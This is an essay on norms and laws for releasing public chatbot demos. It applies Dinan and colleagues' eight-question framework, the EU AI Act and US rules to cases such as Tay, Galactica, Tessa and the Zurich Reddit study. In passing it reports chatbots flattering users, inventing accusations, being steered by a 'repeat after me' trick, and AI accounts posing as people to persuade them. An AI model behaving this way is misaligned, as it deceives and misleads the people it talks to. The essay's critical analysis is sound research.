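The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had objected in the month of the announcement. It doubted that a single organisation could objectively assess the effects of its own work. OpenAI had published a list of general risks with no detailed analysis, and had shown the full model to a few journalists but refused academics access. EFF wanted academics to have full access and developers to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before making such decisions.

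OpenAI partly did this by giving four research organisations access to the full model, though it chose the organisations and kept the final decision. They could advise OpenAI but not overrule it.

EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which a security researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. No company could issue a fix for believable fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. A delay is easiest to defend when somebody can use the time to remove the danger. The comparison therefore works much better for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because software makers could fix the flaws it found.

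### Eight questions for a small demo

Dinan and colleagues wrote their 2021 framework for researchers deciding whether to release a chatbot. They apply its eight topics to a hypothetical group that wants to put a small demo on a website.

| Topic | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Say what the demo is for, and ask whether that purpose requires releasing it in this way |
| Audience | Estimate who will come and how many, including people the group did not mean to attract |
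| Envisioned impact | List possible benefits and harms, starting with what happened to similar systems |
| Testing | Measure how often the chatbot misbehaves, and try it on a smaller group that resembles the audience |
| Outside views | Consult experts and affected people who do not belong to the team |
| Policies | Decide who may enter, how many, and when to withdraw access |
| Transparency | Tell visitors that they are talking to a machine, who runs it, and how it may go wrong |
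| Feedback | Give visitors an easy way to report problems, and use the reports to improve the model |

The most useful question is whether a group needs an open demo to achieve its purpose. Collecting realistic conversations requires members of the public, but academics checking the group's results need access to the model rather than a chat page.

The intended audience should determine the demo's policies. This group could set an age limit, require a password, cap the number of visitors, and withdraw access if it discovered a new danger.

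A cap can make a demo small enough to supervise properly. BlenderBot 3 sent about 12 replies per conversation, and reviewers judged about 1.1% of them inappropriate. If 1,000 visitors each had one such conversation, the chatbot would produce about 130 inappropriate replies. At the speed of the people who reviewed Tessa's transcripts, one person could read all 24,000 messages, including the visitors', in about 12 hours. None of the open demos in this history had a cap close to that low.

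However, if the group gives the password only to people it knows, the demo becomes gated access, and its visitors will probably resemble the cooperative volunteers who tried Tay before its launch. Limiting the number of visitors to a public page keeps the audience small without selecting only polite visitors.

On transparency, Dinan and colleagues doubt that visitors would read a full technical description. They cite research finding that medium-length privacy notices informed people best. A few plain sentences beside the chat box would probably inform visitors better than ten pages behind a link.

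The framework sets no threshold for release, so a developer could answer every question thoughtfully, conclude that its chatbot might hurt people, and open the demo anyway. Dinan and colleagues intended the questions to block useful research only in extreme circumstances, and they acknowledge that people weigh harms differently. For example, if a companion chatbot comforted millions of lonely people and harmed a handful, some ethical theories would favour it and others would not.

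Developers also answer the questions themselves, which worried EFF. Consulting outsiders helps, but it would help more if the developer wrote down in advance which test result would make it cancel the launch, and published both that limit and the actual result.

### Earlier reviews and larger audiences

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, which are more about publishing papers than opening chat demos to the public. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and discuss those consequences routinely. Research leaders should review risks early and praise staff who point them out. Conferences and journals should have reviewers check how well a paper deals with its consequences, and set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

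Two of these would have helped with later chatbots. In an early review, reviewers could have asked who would trust Galactica's articles before Meta advertised them. Praising people who raise concerns takes little effort, and if OpenAI had done so, it might have listened to the specialists who had doubts about the update that made its chatbot flatter users.

Partnership on AI also suggests that researchers discuss consequences in proportion to how much their work advances the field. This spares people who make small improvements from repeating the same warnings, but it works less well for demos. OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a small technical step, yet its consequences came largely from the number of people who used it. The guidance does allow for work that makes a technology "vastly more scalable", which arguably includes a free chat page. The expected audience would be a better guide to how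 much preparation a demo needs.

Solaiman and colleagues focus on access to a model after its release. They divide access into three parts: whether people can afford to run the model, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether it is useful to them. A change in any of these can bring in a different audience even if the developer keeps the same release policy.

For example, if a developer improves a chatbot's Portuguese, it becomes useful to many more people, some of whom will want to misuse it. A filter that works in English may do much worse in Portuguese, and the developer may have nobody who can read the new users' complaints. Solaiman and colleagues note that poor monitoring of some languages has already had dire results on social media.

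They also ask whether a developer can manage the audience a demo attracts. Even with a hosted model, monitoring users and blocking abusers costs more as the audience grows. Age checks may require visitors to hand over private information. Filters that block harmless messages drive people away, so a company competing for users has a reason to loosen them.

This adds a ninth, practical question: who will read the reports if a hundred times as many people come as the developer expects? The developer can avoid this problem by capping the number of visitors. OpenAI had no such cap when ChatGPT drew far more people than its staff had expected.

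### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies and universities outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text as lawmakers revised it in July 2026. The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

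Google could have tested Meena in its laboratory under these exclusions. But the Act can still apply to a model kept inside a company, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use. A company that uses an unreleased model for ordinary work in the EU may therefore have duties under the Act.

An open demo is harder to classify. Under the Act, a developer makes a system available on the market when it supplies the system for use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. Meta or Google would struggle to argue that a free chat page under its own name had nothing to do with its business. A university that sells nothing has a better argument, but it can't be sure of winning.

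Wernick and Meding (2025) argued in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that a demo on a website can count as an AI system, and that the research exclusion mainly protects work within an institution or with a direct partner. Uploading a model for anyone to download may not be covered, even though conferences encourage researchers to do so. Their reading is cautious, and a court might interpret "scientific research" more generously, but a small laboratory could not easily afford the legal dispute.

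The exclusion for testing gives a public demo little protection, since such a demo is meant to show how the chatbot behaves with real users. The Act's procedures for real-world testing apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Developers of these systems need a written testing plan and must usually get participants' informed consent. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so its developer need not follow those procedures, but calling the public launch a test does not exempt the developer from the Act's ordinary duties.

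One of these duties is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm William Fry, the official guidelines include chatbots and social network bots among their examples. Releasing a chatbot under an open-source licence does not remove the duty. A researcher who is unsure whether the research exclusion applies should tell visitors they are dealing with an AI, because adding a sentence to the page is much easier than arguing over whether the law required it.

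The dates matter because the Act takes effect in stages:

- The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms.
- The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025. They cover practices such as harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities (European Commission's *AI Act*).
- The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026).
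- A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026.
- Most duties for high-risk systems have moved to December 2027 or, for systems built into regulated products, August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 and 12 months.

The new ban could affect demos of models that produce images as well as text. It covers systems designed to make such material, and also systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. The European Union mentions filters and refusal training as possible precautions, and suggests that developers who control a system through a web page could let people report misuse. The law takes the method of release into account because a developer can do less about a copy of the model that somebody else runs.

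### People who did not know they were in a test

Everyone who tweeted at Tay could see that it was a chatbot. In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher revealed that he had run a bot on the forum 4chan without telling its users. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model, on millions of posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, then had the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board for days. Its accounts wrote about 15,000 posts in a single day.

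Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled it. More than 300 experts signed a statement condemning the deployment.

Even if the board was already full of such posts and its users expected abuse, that would not give a researcher permission to experiment on them, though it might reduce the harm. Some users spent time arguing with a program they took for a person. They had no chance to refuse, and nobody was ready to help if a post encouraged someone to do something dangerous.

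In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich caused a similar dispute with a more carefully planned study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also had a language model guess users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so that it could adapt its arguments to them.

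The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators told everyone else in April. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

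The researchers had a serious scientific reason for secrecy. People may be harder to persuade when they know an argument comes from a machine, and anyone running a propaganda campaign would hide that fact. A study that labeled every comment as AI-written would not have tested how well undisclosed AI persuades people.

But people can consent to not knowing something. Visitors to Chatbot Arena do so whenever they vote. The Zurich team could have recruited Reddit users who agreed that some replies might come from an AI over the next few months. These people would have been more suspicious than usual, which would have made the results less realistic, but it is reasonable to accept that to avoid inventing a rape survivor to influence someone who may be one.

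It is also unclear whether the AI Act would prevent a repeat of the study within the EU. The researchers could argue that they had built the bots solely for scientific research. If that argument held, the exclusion that spares laboratories paperwork would also remove the duty to disclose. Under the Act's explanatory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, all research should still follow recognised ethical standards, but this leaves most of the oversight to universities.

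The Common Rule is the main set of US federal rules on research with human subjects. It covers studies that a federal agency conducts or funds, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research. A study can involve human subjects if the researchers interact with people to obtain information about them. Such a study normally needs approval from an institutional review board and informed consent from participants. The board can waive consent under certain conditions, including that the risk is minimal and the study would not be practicable without the waiver.

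Partnership on AI points out how much AI work these rules miss. Private companies pay for a large share of it, and the rules have exceptions for reusing existing data and for checking the quality of a service. A federally funded university might therefore need approval for a chat page that a company could open without asking any board. (Separate rules from the FDA cover clinical trials of medical products, whoever pays for them.)

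Boards also focus on participants. They would ask what might happen to a visitor who tells BlenderBot 3 about a suicide plan, but they could easily overlook Marietje Schaake, whom the chatbot called a terrorist although she had never used it. A review of a chatbot that talks about real people should also consider the harm it could do to them.

### When a chatbot counts as a product

American courts and states have begun to treat consumer chatbots as products whose makers owe their users some care. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies settled before a jury could decide whether the design was defective, so the ruling made such claims easier to bring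 without establishing how often they would succeed.

The distinction matters for a demo because a plaintiff might have trouble suing over one offensive sentence, but could complain that the developer had no age check or no response to users who mentioned suicide. Dinan and colleagues would have a research group consider these same features under audience and policies.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must do more for users they know to be children, such as remind them to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York introduced similar requirements on disclosure and on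 responding to suicidal users in November 2025.

California's law exempts bots used only for certain purposes, including customer service and internal research. A laboratory testing a companion chatbot on its own staff could probably rely on that exemption, but a page that anyone can visit would be much harder to call "internal". The chatbot's function and audience matter more under the law than whether its makers call it a demo.

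Product liability usually applies to those who supply products as a business, so a university with a free demo may face less risk than a company, though it could still face a negligence claim. Any developer is safest assuming that a research label will not excuse it from the precautions a similar product would need.

### The eight cases side by side

Some of the eight cases involve several models that reached people in different ways, so the table has twelve rows. Its judgments about whether the public was necessary are based on the purpose the developer gave, not on what the developer eventually learned.

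| Model | Purpose | Who could use it | Did the purpose need the public? | Main safeguards | Could the developer stop it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Study conversation | Any Twitter user | Not for the first tests | Filters, user studies | Yes | Shut down after about 16 hours |
| Meena and LaMDA | Research, later products | Staff, then invited users and a waiting list | Not at first | Safety training, narrow tasks | Yes | No public failure on Tay's scale; Bard followed |
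| BlenderBot 3 | Collect realistic conversations | US adults | Yes | Filters, warnings, reporting | Yes, except for downloaded weights | About 1.1% of replies inappropriate; a better successor |
| Galactica | Help scientists | Anyone | No, scientists could have tested it | Warnings | Chat page only | Withdrawn after two days |
| ChatGPT | Find strengths and weaknesses | Anyone with an account | Partly | Refusal training, classifier | Easily at first, less so once people paid | Became a product |
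| Tessa | Help prevent eating disorders | Visitors to NEDA's website | To help them, yes; to test the upgrade, no | Scripts, which an upgrade supplemented | Yes | Gave diet advice; taken down |
| Therabot | Test a treatment | Trial participants | No | Screening, staff review | Yes | Symptoms improved; still not on sale |
| Alpaca | Support research, find failures | Anyone | Partly | Filter, watermark | Chat page only | Demo closed after eight days |
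| Gemma in AI Studio | Supply developers | Developers, but others could reach it | No | Label for developers | Chat page only | Invented accusations; removed, later restored |
| Ranke-4B | Study the past | Researchers, under the plan | No | Controlled access | Only if the team keeps the weights | Unreleased months after its announcement |
| Chatbot Arena | Rank chatbots by votes | Anyone, now adults only | Yes | Terms of use, moderation | Yes, but it is now a business | Still open; dispute over fairness |
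| Previews of 2026 | Let defenders fix flaws first | Approved organisations | No | Vetting, monitoring | Yes | Public versions followed within weeks or months |

Tay fits the eight questions very well. Microsoft tested it on people unlike its eventual audience, and a better test would probably have exposed the "repeat after me" trick. But Dinan and colleagues knew about Tay when they wrote the framework, so this fit is only weak support for it. Later cases are a fairer test.

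Galactica is the best of these examples. Its purpose did not require public access, and some of its likely visitors could not check a scientific claim. If Meta had answered the questions on audience and transparency honestly, it would have either invited a few hundred scientists first or described the model much more modestly. Gemma's trouble was also foreseeable, since developers should consider people outside the intended audience under the framework, and a chat box on a public website was bound to attract some.

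BlenderBot 3 turned out largely as the norms would suggest. Meta needed ordinary users, warned them, restricted who could use the demo and collected their reports. The chatbot still produced thousands of bad replies, but it also gave Meta data it could not easily have bought. The framework did not protect Schaake, because its advice on transparency and feedback is mostly for the chatbot's users.

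How Tessa does on these questions depends on when someone asks them. The original chatbot would have done well because it had a clear purpose, a suitable audience and a good trial behind it. The upgrade made those answers out of date. Dinan and colleagues advise researchers to check whether their intentions have drifted, but NEDA's intentions stayed the same while the software changed. Developers should repeat the questions after every important update, as Grok's discarded instructions and ChatGPT's flattering update also suggest.

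ChatGPT is the clearest case in which the norms failed to predict the outcome. It had an unlimited audience, made things up and began with a vague research purpose, so a cautious reader of the norms would have recommended a much smaller start. Yet it became one of the most widely used products in the world. The norms can help predict which harms will occur, but they are of little use in predicting whether the public will forgive those harms. Popularity is also a poor measure of safety, and a smaller start might have prevented some harm without preventing the success.

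The framework also barely covers money. Stanford gave hosting costs as one of its two reasons for closing Alpaca's demo, but none of the eight questions covers how long the developer can afford to run the page. Solaiman and colleagues do count such costs. Chatbot Arena attracted the public participation it needed, but its ranking became so valuable that companies began testing many versions to find the one voters liked best. A review in 2023 would probably have missed this, because almost nobody was competing for first place yet.

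The previews of 2026 show a gap in the list of harms. The three kinds in the 2021 paper all involve a bad reply, but the developers of the 2026 models feared that people would misuse correct answers. The question about unintended uses covers that danger in principle, but it would not have helped Anthropic foresee that the government might order the company to cut off every foreign user within three days of a public launch.

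These judgements were made in hindsight, when warnings are easy to find. The cases are also few, and were chosen because they are well known. Chatbots usually become well known by failing badly or succeeding enormously, so the table leaves out small demos that a few hundred people tried and forgot. If most of those went well, open demos are safer than the table suggests, but if they caused harm that journalists didn't report, open demos may be more dangerous.

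A better test would start from a complete list, such as every chat demo posted on one hosting site in a given year. Reviewers could answer the eight questions from each developer's launch documents without knowing what happened next, and other researchers could then record complaints, harmful replies and closures. If the demos with poor answers caused more harm per user, developers would have a much stronger reason to take the questions seriously than the twelve famous examples give them.
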